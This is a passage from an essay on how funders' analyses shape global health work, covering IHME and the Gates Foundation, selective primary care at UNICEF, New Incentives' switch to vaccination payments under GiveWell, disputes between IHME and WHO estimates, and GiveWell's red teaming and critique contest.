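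A former employee made a more serious allegation, telling The Nation that the institute's methods often served to produce the results it wanted, or the story that Murray thought the foundation wanted. This person also complained about charts made to order for Bill Gates, which took up thousands of hours of staff time a year, and said that "it really did feel like we were consultants for the Gates Foundation".

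By this account, the institute guessed what answer the foundation wanted, so the foundation didn't need to ask for it. The evidence is thin, since it is one anonymous person's opinion of what the director thought someone else wanted. The foundation and IHME both refused The Nation's interview requests.

IHME's main results count against the broadest version of the charge, that it adjusted its estimates to suit the foundation that funds it. IHME put heart disease and stroke near the top of the world's burden while the foundation spent its money on malaria, vaccines and HIV. Its researchers also published a finding that donors paid little attention to burden. These estimates made the foundation's priorities look odd, yet it gave IHME larger grants in 2017 and 2026.

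The allegation is more believable for work in which the foundation has a direct interest. IHME has estimated that the foundation's vaccination efforts saved 1.5 million children and that another of its programmes prevented 100,178 HIV infections in India. These figures may be correct, but a researcher who wants to please a funder has more opportunity to do so when evaluating that funder's programme than when ranking 375 diseases worldwide, where thousands of outside collaborators have a stake in the result.

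In 2018 Murray told his staff that IHME was creating a unit to serve private clients, with the strong support of the foundation, the university and the institute's board. He later signed a three-year, $1.5 million contract with the oil company Chevron. A contract of that size does little to make IHME independent of the foundation, which had just granted it $279 million.

### Mayors with no grant to protect

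All these witnesses had some connection to a funder, so it is hard to tell whether they believed what they said or were being cautious. Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini ran a cleaner test of persuasion in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). In experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, they gave evidence to officials who had nothing to gain by agreeing with it, then observed what the officials did.

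In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they heard them. In another, researchers told randomly chosen mayors about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Their municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters than the others. Because the mayors were chosen at random, we can estimate the effect of hearing about the research without relying on their explanations of why they acted.

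Evidence can therefore change what officials do when no grant depends on it, so a grantee who follows a funder's number is not necessarily yielding to financial pressure. But the effect was modest even for a policy that is cheap and brings in money. Moving funds from HIV to heart disease because of a burden estimate would take them away from patients and staff who already depend on them, and a briefing would probably persuade fewer health ministers to do that.

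## Case histories: organisations that changed when the analysis changed

Some organisations have abandoned their main programme after a funder's analysis ranked other work higher. That meant giving something up, which a mayor who sends out reminder letters doesn't have to do. The histories of these organisations are more revealing than grant totals because they show what each one was doing beforehand.

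### The Rockefeller Foundation's short list

In September 1978 delegates from 134 governments met at Alma-Ata, in Soviet Kazakhstan, and endorsed a declaration on primary health care, an idea the WHO and UNICEF had promoted together. The declaration covered clean water, food, education and family planning as well as clinics and medicines, and it gave communities a part in running their own care. Its goal was health for all by 2000.

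*Selective Primary Health Care* (Walsh and Warren 1980, first published in 1979) called this goal "above reproach" but unaffordable. Julia Walsh was at Harvard's medical school, but Kenneth Warren worked for a funder, the Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy that had long supported campaigns against single diseases.

They proposed to start with the diseases that did the most harm and were easiest to control. For each infection they asked how many people had it, how often it killed, how badly it disabled the survivors and whether anyone could control it at a reasonable cost. Lassa fever had killed 30–66% of patients in the known outbreaks, but there was no vaccine and nobody knew how it spread. Roundworm infected a billion people but rarely killed them. Malaria killed about a million children in Africa alone, and both spraying and drugs worked against it. They therefore put malaria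 in the top group, with diarrhoea, measles, whooping cough, newborn tetanus and schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms.

Walsh and Warren's package for young children and women of childbearing age consisted of vaccinations, encouragement to breastfeed, malaria tablets for feverish children, and oral rehydration salts, which replace the fluid lost through diarrhoea. Mobile teams would visit every four to six months. They used the cost of a health service in Botswana, $1.26 per patient contact, to estimate that the package would avert the death of an infant or young child for $200–250. The median for existing projects that offered basic care was $700, and public water supplies and sanitation cost $3,600–4,300 per death averted.

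This comparison was more favourable to the package than it appears. The $700 came from projects that had treated real villages. Nobody had yet tried the package, and its estimate assumed that it would reach half the children and mothers in an area. The basic-care projects ranged from $144 to $20,000, so the cheapest already cost less than the package was expected to. Walsh and Warren also acknowledged that their calculation counted only deaths. It left out, for example, that a nearby water supply might free women from carrying water.

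### UNICEF changes course

*The Origins of Primary Health Care and Selective Primary Health Care* (Cueto, 2004) describes how debates over the Alma-Ata declaration led to this narrower approach. The Rockefeller Foundation supported the approach by sponsoring a small conference in 1979, based on the original paper, at its centre in Bellagio, Italy. The president of the World Bank, the head of the American aid agency and a vice-president of the Ford Foundation helped organise it, so the analysis almost immediately reached people who controlled large budgets.

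UNICEF changed most visibly. James Grant, an economist and lawyer whose father had been a Rockefeller Foundation doctor in China, became its executive director in January 1980. He thought international agencies had limited money and brief political opportunities, so they should turn general goals into specific actions with deadlines. Under him, UNICEF moved away from the broad approach it had helped launch and promoted four measures known as GOBI: growth monitoring, oral rehydration, breastfeeding and immunisation.

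The list suggests that UNICEF adopted the paper's principle more than its calculations. Walsh and Warren's package did not include growth monitoring (weighing children regularly to find those who are not growing properly). It did include malaria tablets, and malaria was one of the paper's top priorities, but later versions did not include them. Cueto notes that the four measures seemed easy to monitor and could produce results quickly, which made it easier to raise money for them.

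Grant's own beliefs probably explain most of the change at UNICEF. His outlook was similar to the paper's, and Cueto says the proposal greatly influenced the agency, but he could have reached a similar programme without it. His appointment also resembles selection, except that UNICEF's leadership changed rather than the funder's choice of grantee. Money had more influence on governments. Because most international agencies preferred the selective approach, many Latin American health ministries set up an underfunded primary care programme and concentrated on one or two of the GOBI measures. A ministry could do that without believing the measures were the best use of its money.

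Without the paper, donors would probably still have retreated from the Alma-Ata plan. The WHO had little money for new health centres or clean water. During the 1980s, many poor countries faced recession and heavy debts, while conservative governments in rich countries cut aid for health. The WHO had already been expanding immunisation since 1974, and the eradication of smallpox in 1980 made it more popular with donors. The paper gave donors a respectable argument and a cost per death averted for something many of them already wanted to do.

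### The objection from Alma-Ata's supporters

Kenneth Newell, who had helped develop the idea of primary health care at the WHO, called the selective version "a threat" and a "counter-revolution". He thought it had obvious appeal to funders looking for short-term goals and could do real damage.

In *Why Health Improves*, Rifkin and Walt (1986) considered the views of Alma-Ata's supporters and of Walsh and Warren irreconcilable. As they saw it, Alma-Ata's supporters wanted people to gain control over the conditions that made them ill, which takes a long time and involves schools, farms and incomes as well as medicine. Walsh and Warren wanted to reduce disease at the lowest cost, and left the choice of methods to professionals. If Rifkin and Walt were right, a better cost estimate would not have settled the argument, because the two sides had different goals.

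Other critics attacked the analysis itself. Rifkin and Walt report that Peter Berman thought cost-effectiveness analysis was the wrong tool for such complicated problems, and that Oscar Gish accused Walsh and Warren of ignoring existing health services. Debabar Banerji objected that the approach treated people with priority diseases and left everyone else to suffer.

Walsh and Warren gave respiratory infections only medium priority because they thought treatment was expensive and unproven. They knew of a project in India in which penicillin had halved deaths among children with signs of pneumonia, but they wanted more evidence before anyone used it on a large scale. The later packages left these infections out too, apparently because many countries did not allow health workers without medical training to give the antibiotics needed for treatment. Donors later spent very little on acute respiratory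 infections relative to their burden. Their low place on an influential list may have contributed, but the practical obstacles behind that ranking would also have discouraged donors.

Walsh and Warren called their plan an "interim strategy", to last until countries could afford full primary care. In Ghana, health managers interviewed for *Primary healthcare implementation in practice* believed that scarce resources, donor influence and a lack of political will had made it permanent. *Lives in the balance* adds that by the early 1980s some specialists worried that child health was displacing maternal health. Programmes for village health workers also suffered early, according to *Visualising Primary Health Care*, partly because much of their work was hard to measure.

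These are real costs, but the critics were comparing a programme that donors would fund with one they mostly would not. In Colombia, the share of infants vaccinated against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from 9% in 1975 to 87% in 1990, after a national campaign supported by the government, teachers, priests and the Red Cross. Infant mortality fell over the same period. The campaign was not the only cause, but it is hard to argue that Colombia's children should have waited for the full Alma-Ata programme. The critics' best point is that donors could then cite vaccination rates as a success and never return to the water supplies and clinics they had postponed.

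### New Incentives drops its first programme

New Incentives is a much smaller case but far better documented. Svetha Janumpalli founded the charity in 2011 after reading research on conditional cash transfers, which pay people for actions such as visiting a clinic. Its first programme in Nigeria paid pregnant women with HIV to give birth in a health facility and take medicines that stop the virus passing to the baby. GiveWell recommended its first grant to the charity in 2014. Good Ventures gave $100,000 in each of 2014 and 2015, and the Lampert Family Foundation gave $300,000 (GiveWell, 2016).

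New Incentives first changed its plan in 2015. It had found too few women with HIV to justify its costs, so it began also paying other pregnant women to give birth in health facilities. GiveWell's model had little to do with this change.

In October 2016 GiveWell published its verdict on that programme. The payments seemed to lead more women to give birth in a health facility. In early results from a trial among women with HIV, 48% of those offered payments did so, compared with 27% of the others. But the trial's payments were much larger than the current programme's, and GiveWell could not tell how many babies' lives facility births would save. It found no randomised trial that had measured this. The closest evidence came from two trials in which training traditional birth attendants had reduced newborn deaths by 30–45%.

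Staff therefore guessed the effect on deaths, and each chose how much to value a newborn's life compared with a one-year-old's. Most valued the one-year-old more, which counted against New Incentives. The median estimate put the programme about level with giving people cash, whereas GiveWell generally wanted a charity to do at least two to three times as well. GiveWell described the estimate as extremely rough and based mainly on intuition, so it reflected a lack of evidence for the programme rather than evidence that the programme had failed.

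GiveWell was considering three offers and planned to let New Incentives choose. The first was about $1.2 million to help New Incentives adjust to losing GiveWell's support, since it relied heavily on that support and a sudden end could do serious harm. The second was up to about half the cost of continuing the programme and testing its effect on newborn deaths, if other funders paid the rest. The third was support for the team if it started something more cost-effective. New Incentives chose to close the programme and test payments for vaccinating infants, an idea it had first explored in 2014.

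| Date | Programme | Estimate, as a multiple of cash | What GiveWell recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Payments for giving birth in a health facility | about 1 | no place among its top charities |
| November 2016 | Payments for vaccination | 3–4 | $163,563 for a pilot, plus $205,024 to close the old programme |
| November 2017 | Payments for vaccination | about 5 | $5.9 million to run the programme during a trial |
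| March 2025 | Payments for vaccination | 22 | $19.1 million to extend the programme in nine states |

The two organisations describe the switch slightly differently. New Incentives says it reassessed the evidence and switched on that basis. GiveWell's *New Incentives — General Support (November 2017)* (2018) says the decision followed conversations with GiveWell, and adds that vaccination was one of GiveWell's priority programmes while facility births were not. Both accounts can be true, but GiveWell's makes it clear that New Incentives knew which programme had the better chance of further funding.

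Cost-effectiveness estimates also shaped the details of the new programme. New Incentives' *Pilot*, the proposal for the first four months, made each payment to a mother conditional on her child receiving the vaccines that a published review ranked as most cost-effective. A mother still qualified if her child missed a dose of oral polio vaccine, which ranked lower. The charity also asked GiveWell whether its plan for measuring results would be satisfactory.

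GiveWell's *A conversation with Svetha Janumpalli and Patrick Stadler* (2016) reports that one Nigerian state considered halting the vaccination pilot because New Incentives had ended its payments for facility births. Officials there worried that the charity had come only to collect data. Their suspicion was reasonable, because New Incentives had replaced one programme with another soon after a review in California.

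### A trial designed for one reader

The 2017 grant paid for New Incentives to operate until May 2020 while IDinsight, which also ran GiveWell's surveys on moral weights, tested whether the payments raised vaccination rates. GiveWell had estimated in advance that an increase of 6.1 percentage points would make the programme about three times as cost-effective as cash, which was competitive with the existing top charities. An increase of 17 points would make it about twelve times as cost-effective as cash, ahead of the Against Malaria Foundation.

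The trial was more likely to detect the larger effect than the smaller one. Clinics had to be far enough apart that mothers would not travel to one offering payments, and the researchers excluded many that were insecure or remote, which left fewer clinics to study. GiveWell accepted that the study might miss an effect of six points, so a programme just good enough to qualify could have appeared to do nothing. It also set aside $634,660 of the grant for an orderly closure if the result was clearly negative or GiveWell decided not to continue.

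After the trial's good result, GiveWell named New Incentives a top charity in November 2020, estimating that the programme doubled the proportion of children fully immunised. New Incentives (2020) announced a grant of $16.8 million for expansion. The charity grew from 98 clinics during the trial to 7,189 in 2025. In October 2025, according to New Incentives, GiveWell re-evaluated its original grant at 25 times its benchmark, up from the 11 times it had predicted. This is encouraging, though GiveWell was assessing its own prediction.

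GiveWell chose New Incentives partly because the two already had similar aims. When it made the 2016 grant, GiveWell (2017) praised the charity as "aligned with us" in aiming to be very cost-effective and transparent. These shared aims help explain why GiveWell backed the team, but not why the team stopped paying for facility births. Persuasion and pressure could both explain that change, since the evidence for vaccines was stronger and New Incentives' funding depended on switching. The proposed exit grant would have eased the pressure, but it would not have replaced GiveWell as a long-term funder.

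New Incentives may be completely convinced by the evidence, but it would act in much the same way if it only wanted to keep GiveWell's funding. Seeing what it did without that money would help to show which explanation is right, but it hasn't yet had to manage without it. By March 2025 GiveWell had directed more than $130 million to the charity. GiveWell's *New Incentives — Extension of Support in Northern Nigeria (March 2025)* gave only a 20% chance that another funder would independently commit more than $5 million by January 2026.

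Without GiveWell's analysis, New Incentives would probably have tried to keep paying for facility births for as long as it could find donors. But it might have moved to vaccination by itself, since it had explored the idea in 2014. The trial depended more clearly on GiveWell, which thought it very unlikely to have happened otherwise because its purpose was to inform GiveWell's own decision. Donors and governments unconnected to GiveWell now have evidence on vaccination payments that they would otherwise lack.

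Some of the Nigerian objections resemble those made against selective primary care. Officials and other groups have questioned whether the programme can last and why New Incentives uses its own staff instead of clinic workers. Another concern is that its small stipends for vaccinators could make clinics less willing to run outreach sessions unpaid. GiveWell says it has little evidence on the size of such effects, because New Incentives has not yet withdrawn its support anywhere. When the programme expands to new areas, GiveWell's model does include a deduction for the harm that ending the payments might do.

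### Encouraging new charities

GiveWell wanted its support for New Incentives to influence potential charity founders. In the 2016 verdict, it said it was thinking about how to encourage others to start similar organisations, and it was willing to fund the New Incentives team to create a new organisation aimed at becoming a top charity. In 2017, it hoped that if New Incentives succeeded, academics and non-profits would see that this could be done. It left that benefit out of its estimate as too speculative.

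A founder who designs a charity around GiveWell's criteria may believe the estimate or may simply see where money is available. Comparing plans before and after the first grant would reveal as little about this as it did for the WHO's work on high blood pressure, because the founder has no earlier programme to give up. New Incentives is an intermediate case, since an existing team designed its second programme with GiveWell's requirements in mind.

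A funder can influence charities' plans this way only if they know what it offers. In its list of past mistakes, GiveWell says it discovered in 2016 that some organisations misunderstood its process. Some thought it could recommend a programme for only three years, and others did not know that it gave top charities "incentive grants" of a million dollars. In response, GiveWell made one staff member responsible for talking to potential applicants.

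### Deworming charities and a doubtful study

GiveWell once ranked the charities that treat children for intestinal worms well above cash transfers. In an older post, it said its calculations had directly led it to prioritise filling these charities' funding gaps over funding GiveDirectly, which gives people cash. It did this even though it thought GiveDirectly was the strongest organisation it had ever seen and considered the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, one of the deworming charities, weaker.

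GiveWell's case for deworming depended on the possibility that treated children would earn more as adults. It relied heavily on one major study that had found a large effect on consumption. The evidence for short-term health benefits was limited, which made such a large long-term effect surprising. GiveWell therefore reduced the estimate to allow for the chance that the finding would not replicate, but admitted that the size of this reduction was "not well-grounded in data". Someone who doubted the study more could have applied a bigger reduction and ranked deworming below cash transfers without any new evidence.

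Deworming is no longer among the programmes of GiveWell's top charities. GiveWell has also raised its threshold considerably since the older post, so deworming could have left the list without a large fall in its estimate.

This case is weaker evidence of influence over charities than the New Incentives case. A charity set up to treat worms can do little in response to a lower estimate except find different donors, shrink or take on another programme. GiveWell can change how many children receive treatment by choosing whom to fund, even if no deworming charity changes its mind. Without the high estimate, these charities would probably have received less from GiveWell's donors.

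### GiveDirectly keeps giving cash

In October 2016 GiveWell's staff thought that New Incentives' programme for facility births and GiveDirectly's cash transfers did about the same amount of good per dollar. New Incentives changed its programme within weeks, but GiveDirectly did not, even though nets and deworming did much more good per dollar than cash according to GiveWell's model.

New Incentives wanted to become a GiveWell top charity and could not do so with its existing programme. GiveDirectly was already on the list, and a low ranking meant it got less of GiveWell's money but kept its place. GiveWell also had a reason to value a charity that delivered cash well, because it used cash as the standard that other programmes had to beat.

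Changing would also have been a larger step for GiveDirectly. New Incentives used cash to get people into clinics, so it could pay for a different kind of visit and still use its staff's skills. GiveDirectly exists to let poor people decide what to buy, and it would have given up that principle if it had bought them mosquito nets instead, even if the nets saved many lives.

Besides its principles, GiveDirectly needed donors who would fund cash transfers despite their low ranking. It is no longer one of GiveWell's top charities but still gives out cash, so it must have funding that doesn't depend on being on that list. Its donors may not all be independent of GiveWell, since some may have discovered the charity through its earlier recommendation. Still, having other donors lets a charity treat a low estimate as one opinion about its work, rather than as the financial problem it would be if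 the charity relied on the evaluator for most of its budget.

GiveDirectly's persistence looks better now that GiveWell has more than tripled its estimate of the main cash programme's cost-effectiveness. If GiveDirectly had switched programmes to score better in GiveWell's model, it would have abandoned one that GiveWell had seriously undervalued. Nets and vaccination payments still rank higher, so donors who followed the ranking did not necessarily choose badly. Cash also remains below GiveWell's funding bar, so the new estimate has brought GiveDirectly no obvious reward from GiveWell.

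## Rival estimates and outside checks

GiveWell learned from new studies that it had undervalued cash transfers. Errors in burden estimates are harder to find, because a country that registers few of its deaths has no true count to compare an estimate with. The best available test is often another organisation's estimate of the same deaths.

### Malaria deaths in 2010

In its first burden study, published in 2012, IHME estimated that malaria had killed 1,238,000 people in 2010, while the WHO estimated 655,000. Tichenor and Sridhar also give both organisations' figures for people aged five and over, and subtracting these from the totals gives the figures for children under five.

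| Age at death | IHME | WHO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under five | 714,000 | about 563,000 | about 151,000 |
| Five and over | 524,000 | about 92,000 | about 432,000 |
| All ages | 1,238,000 | 655,000 | 583,000 |

About three-quarters of the gap comes from the estimates for people aged five and over. IHME's figure for children under five was only 27% higher than the WHO's, but its figure for everyone else was nearly six times the WHO's.

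The disagreement about older people was largely about fevers. Many of them died without a diagnosis, so the estimates depend partly on verbal autopsies, in which relatives may remember a fever that many diseases could have caused. Tichenor and Sridhar link IHME's high figure for adults to its handling of deaths in the category "fever of unknown cause". Mathers reports that a WHO expert meeting also attributed the figure to IHME's interpretation of verbal autopsies.

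The WHO's experts were judging a competitor, and identifying the source of the difference did not settle who was right. Some of those fevers were surely malaria, but nobody had tested the patients. In 2020 Mathers wrote that the two organisations' estimates had moved closer on some diseases but still differed widely on malaria in adults.

Estimates of who dies from malaria affect which programmes look worthwhile. A programme for children under five addresses 86% of malaria deaths by the WHO's figures but only 58% by IHME's. IHME's lower figure strengthens the case for protecting adults as well.

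Tichenor and Sridhar suggest that the Gates Foundation's interest in eradicating malaria may have influenced IHME's estimate. They offer no direct evidence, and some of IHME's other figures are evidence against it. GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) reports that a United Nations (UN) group's estimate of malaria deaths among young children in Chad was about 2.5 times IHME's. An institute that wanted malaria to look as deadly as possible would not have published such a low figure.

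### Maternal deaths and the starting point

Two estimates can be close for a recent year and still imply different amounts of progress. Four UN agencies estimated that 358,000 women died in 2008 from causes related to pregnancy or childbirth. IHME's figure was 342,900, only about 4% lower. But Tichenor and Sridhar report a marked difference between the two sources for 1990, so the estimates implied different declines in maternal deaths.

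In an invented example, one source estimates 400,000 maternal deaths in 1990 and another estimates 550,000, while both estimate 350,000 in 2008. Deaths fell by about 13% according to the first source and 36% according to the second. A donor could call the same maternity programmes a disappointment or a success, depending on which source it used.

Mathers traces the disagreement over trends in Africa to surveys that ask people whether their brothers and sisters are still alive. IHME and the UN agencies interpret the answers differently, so they reach different estimates of how many women of childbearing age died from any cause, and therefore of how many died in pregnancy or childbirth.

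Staff at a hospital in Malawi told the anthropologist Clare Wendland that they were shocked by the low international estimates of maternal deaths in their country. One asked why they still saw so much public mourning every day if the country was about to meet its target. The staff couldn't judge the national rate from their own wards, because a hospital sees the most dangerous births, and they had no other way to check the estimates.

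### How to tell which estimate is wrong

Malaria was not an isolated case. Mathers lists other large differences between IHME's estimates and those of the WHO or other UN bodies.

| Quantity | IHME | WHO or other UN body |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths under age five, 2010 | 850,000 | 1.4 million |
| Deaths from all causes at ages 5–14, 2010 | 817,000 | 1.44 million |
| Tuberculosis cases in children, about 2013 | under 200,000 | 530,000 |

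When two estimates are this far apart, at least one must be badly wrong, but it takes further evidence to tell which. Countries had notified the WHO of about 350,000 child tuberculosis cases in 2012, well above IHME's estimate for 2013. For ages 5–14, researchers who later analysed household surveys arrived at a figure much closer to the UN's. IHME was therefore probably wrong in both cases. Mathers, who ran the rival estimates, chose these examples, so they do not show how often IHME was wrong. He also says that many of IHME's results were similar to the WHO's.

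Local records can show that a global estimate is wrong without leading to a correction. *In the eye of the beholder* (Pisani and Kok, 2017) describes an unnamed African country where an international group estimated fewer deaths than the country had registered. The register was incomplete, so the true number must have been higher still. Local researchers suggested adjustments, but the group replied that it could not change its global model for one country.

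Competition has also improved the estimates. The WHO adopted IHME's technique of combining many models in its own homicide estimates. Pisani and Kok credit IHME and other academic groups with making some governments and international agencies re-examine, and be more open about, their data and methods. Before IHME, the international agencies had almost a monopoly on this expertise.

### The checks IHME refused

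A rival estimate can reveal that something is wrong, but finding out why usually requires access to the data and the model. In the dispute over pneumonia deaths, for example, the Gates Foundation was concerned because of its work on vaccines, and invited IHME, the WHO, its advisers and independent experts to discuss the difference. They identified several possible reasons for it, including different totals for child deaths and different rules for choosing the main cause of a death.

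They recommended measuring how much each cause mattered by running both groups' methods on the same data and removing one type of data at a time. According to Mathers, nobody did this because IHME would not share its datasets or software. The proposal came from a meeting organised by IHME's main funder, so either the foundation had less control over the institute than critics suppose, or it chose not to insist that IHME share them.

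IHME had planned to share decisions about its first study with outsiders. Nine of the fifteen original members of the study's core team, including Mathers, came from other institutions. He and four other outside members withdrew in about 2011 and 2012 because IHME would not give them access to the data. WHO staff then declined to be authors of the papers, and the WHO did not endorse the results.

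Other researchers had similar trouble. A team comparing IHME's child mortality estimates with the UN's repeatedly asked IHME for its data. IHME replied that its staff were too busy, and ten months after publishing the estimates it still hadn't said when it would release the data. Sam Clark, a demographer at Ohio State University, told The Nation that he faced years of "obfuscation and blatant noncooperation" when he asked for the code behind one of IHME's tools.

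In 2012 the University of Washington and the Gates Foundation commissioned an external evaluation of IHME. The evaluators found it "not consistent in when and to whom it shares methods", data sources and authorship. They also thought its resources had created "an unhealthy imbalance in the field", and asked the foundation to make IHME more accountable and transparent. Their criticism is stronger evidence than a rival's complaint because IHME's own backers ordered the evaluation. The foundation would not tell The Nation whether it had acted on the recommendation.

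Peer review is supposed to catch errors without such disputes, but Peter Byass, a professor of global health in Sweden, pointed out that no reviewer could check the 5,000 pages of tables and figures that accompany some IHME papers. Mathers adds that The Lancet often asked reviewers for comments within days or a week. Richard Horton, the journal's editor, told The Nation that reviewers had enough time and that publication itself holds IHME accountable, because other scientists can read the papers and write in to object. Scientists can object to a result that looks wrong, but without the data they have a much harder time identifying the mistake.

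IHME defends its estimates as transparent and says it publishes their uncertainty. It also says that some of its data are confidential, which is a good reason to withhold them. Mathers replies that IHME refused to give UN analysts even datasets whose confidential parts it could have removed.

Some organisations stopped relying on IHME. In October 2017 the World Bank's president, Jim Kim, announced that the Bank would produce its index of health and education in partnership with IHME. After Bank staff objected to the imputation, the two produced separate measures. In 2018 the WHO tried to adopt IHME's index of access to health care for tracking the UN's development goals. The UN's expert group on indicators raised a similar objection, rejecting the index as too far removed from countries' own data.

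### A circular study of bed nets

A model can also mislead researchers who use its results as if they were measurements. The demographer Stéphane Helleringer gave The Nation the example of a 2015 study of aid for mosquito nets. The study used IHME's estimates of malaria deaths to argue that the aid was saving lives. But where IHME lacked records of malaria deaths, it had based its estimates partly on how many nets people had.

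Suppose, with invented figures, that a model lowers its estimate of malaria deaths by 5% for every ten-percentage-point increase in net coverage. A donor pays for enough nets to raise coverage by 40 points, and the estimate falls by 20%. It would have fallen by the same amount even if mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide and the nets had saved nobody. A study that used these estimates to evaluate the aid would report the modellers' assumption as evidence that the aid had worked.

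Eran Bendavid of Stanford University, who co-wrote the study, accepted the criticism and called it "a real issue for my paper". He said that IHME produces the most estimates for places where data are scarcest, so researchers are strongly tempted to use them as the standard. IHME told The Nation that it doesn't police how people use its estimates.

Because of this circularity, the study could not show whether this particular aid had worked, although randomised trials have found that nets reduce malaria. GiveWell's comparison of households on either side of provincial borders in the DRC avoided the problem for malaria infections, because it used observed infections instead of a model that already took net coverage into account.

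### The COVID-19 projections

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, IHME published estimates that anyone could soon compare with actual deaths. It projected a far less severe outbreak in the United States than other groups did. On 31 March 2020, Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's response, used IHME's charts at a press briefing to show the epidemic rapidly winding down.

According to The Nation, the data scientist Youyang Gu later reviewed IHME's forecasts and concluded that throughout April they led millions of Americans to believe the epidemic would be over by June. He also thought many states had reopened because of the forecasts. The second claim is harder to establish, because politicians had other reasons to reopen, and a president eager to play down the danger might have found another forecast to support him.

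Ruth Etzioni, a public health researcher at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center, criticised how IHME handled the error. She said that IHME had replaced a bad model, but that Murray told the public the projected deaths had risen because people were no longer keeping their distance. The new model and the change in behaviour could both have raised the projections. Running the old and new models on the same data would have separated their effects.

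In the Los Angeles Times, Murray responded to the wider criticism by saying that "many people do not understand how modeling works". This is probably true of the public, but it does not answer Gu and Etzioni, who understand modeling. He kept presenting projections many months ahead on television, while many other researchers limited theirs to a few weeks.

In Mathers's opinion, the episode damaged IHME's reputation. It also suggests why mistakes in IHME's other work attract less attention. Americans were counting COVID-19 deaths every day, so the public could see within months that the projections were wrong. There is no comparable count for checking a model of malaria deaths in the Central African Republic.

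### A reporting standard and a plan for one study

By 2014 the WHO's advisers on health statistics, including Murray, worried that outsiders could not see why estimates differed. They set up a working group that wrote the Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting (GATHER), a checklist of what researchers should report when they publish health estimates. Two medical journals published it in 2016, and both IHME and the WHO promised to follow it.

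Mathers says it improved matters considerably. IHME began to release its code, list its data sources in more detail and document its methods better. But in 2020 he thought outsiders still could not fully reproduce even a single result. Most lacked the staff and computing power, and IHME usually did not publish the datasets behind its models. Before running a model, IHME also corrects the data for known biases, fills gaps and gives some sources more weight. It had not fully documented those steps, which may account for much of the difference between two estimates.

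In May 2018 Murray and the WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, signed an agreement to produce a single burden study. Tedros had been on IHME's founding board. Under the plan, The Lancet would publish the main findings before the WHO used them in official documents. Tichenor and Sridhar warned that the agreement could create a monopoly on global health data.

The plan faced practical obstacles. The WHO produces many of its estimates jointly with other UN agencies, which would have had to agree to any change. IHME had also started making its own population estimates, so the two organisations could agree on a country's death rate and still publish different numbers of deaths. In 2020 Mathers complained that the WHO was printing inconsistent figures from both sources in its reports. He expected later leaders to rebuild the WHO's own statistical work. A single study has not replaced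 the WHO's own estimates, which it was still publishing in October 2026.

With only one study, officials would have avoided the confusion of choosing between two figures, but mistakes would have been harder to notice. GiveWell found a problem in its own grantmaking because it could still compare IHME's estimates with another source.

### What GiveWell learned by comparing sources

Between August and November 2023, GiveWell assigned about five researchers at a time to "red team" its four top charities by looking for flaws in the case for each. They spent two weeks on each charity, and most had little experience of the programme. The review led GiveWell to end its almost exclusive reliance on IHME's burden figures.

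The clearest example came from the Nigerian states where New Incentives pays for vaccinations. States with higher child mortality in IHME's estimates tended to have lower child mortality in the UN group's. GiveWell had relied heavily on IHME's figures to decide where the charity should work. If the UN's figures were better, GiveWell might have been choosing the wrong states.

GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, describes how checking disease burden data changed its grants. GiveWell directed more than $29 million in new funding to malaria programmes in Chad after concluding that IHME had greatly underestimated the disease there. It decided not to renew a $20 million net campaign in Anambra, Nigeria, because the burden there was lower than it had thought. In total, it estimates that these checks led it to make about $34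 million in grants that it probably would not have made otherwise, and to withhold about $14 million that it probably would have granted.

Those sums add up to about 14% of the roughly $340 million that GiveWell granted in 2024. This is some of the best evidence that burden estimates can affect funding. GiveWell gave more because it had changed its estimate of the number of deaths, not because malaria had become worse in Chad or because it had found a new treatment. But the totals are GiveWell's own rough guesses, and they measure the effect on a funder that uses burden estimates in its model, not on the priorities of the charities it supports.

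GiveWell now combines two editions of IHME's study with other sources for vitamin A programmes, because switching to the newer edition had substantially lowered its estimates of cost-effectiveness. Averaging reduces the error if one source is badly wrong, but it helps less if the sources rely on the same few surveys, since they may then share an error.

### GiveWell pays its critics

GiveWell publishes its spreadsheets, so critics can change an input and see how the result changes. Its list of mistakes includes one from November 2018, when staff counted the same funding gap twice and recommended $100,000 too much for a deworming programme. The programme that stood to receive the extra money told GiveWell about the error. The programme's staff could have kept quiet, although they had a $10 million grant and a relationship with GiveWell to protect.

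GiveWell is less open than this suggests because it often publishes its work late. In November 2025, it had 22 grants with no published explanation three months after approval.

In September 2022 GiveWell announced a contest for critiques of its cost-effectiveness analyses. It received 49 entries and awarded two first prizes of $20,000 each, eight prizes of $5,000 each, and $500 to each of the other 39 entrants. It gave another $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute, a research group whose earlier critique had helped inspire the contest. The awards totaled $119,500. A GiveWell researcher found 100 separate suggestions in the entries.

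Noah Haber won a first prize for showing how uncertainty can lead GiveWell to choose worse programmes. Suppose GiveWell knows that programme A does exactly 10 times as much good as cash. Programme B does 8 times as much, but the evidence is poor, so GiveWell's estimate is equally likely to be 4 or 12. If GiveWell always funds the programme with the higher estimate, it will choose B half the time and achieve 9 times as much good as cash on average, whereas choosing A every time would achieve 10. This problem, known as the optimiser's curse, favours programmes with weak evidence.

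Haber proposed running the model many times with different plausible values for each input. GiveWell agreed that it needed a more systematic approach but worried that Haber's would make its models harder to understand. GiveWell already made some adjustments case by case, including a large one for deworming.

The other first prize went to Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present for a critique of the analysis of water treatment. GiveWell expected their suggestions to change its estimate for one programme by about 5–10%, and thought they had probably found a small error in its calculation of how its grants affect other funders. It rejected their proposal to include another trial, because it found the trial's implied effect on deaths implausible and including the trial would have greatly changed the overall result. GiveWell explained these reasons, so readers can decide whether they agree.

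GiveWell expected the contest to shift some money between programmes but not to add or remove a recommended charity. The modest result may mean the analysis was already sound, but GiveWell also chose the winners and decided which criticisms to accept, so it was partly judging its own work.

### One critic rebuilds the model

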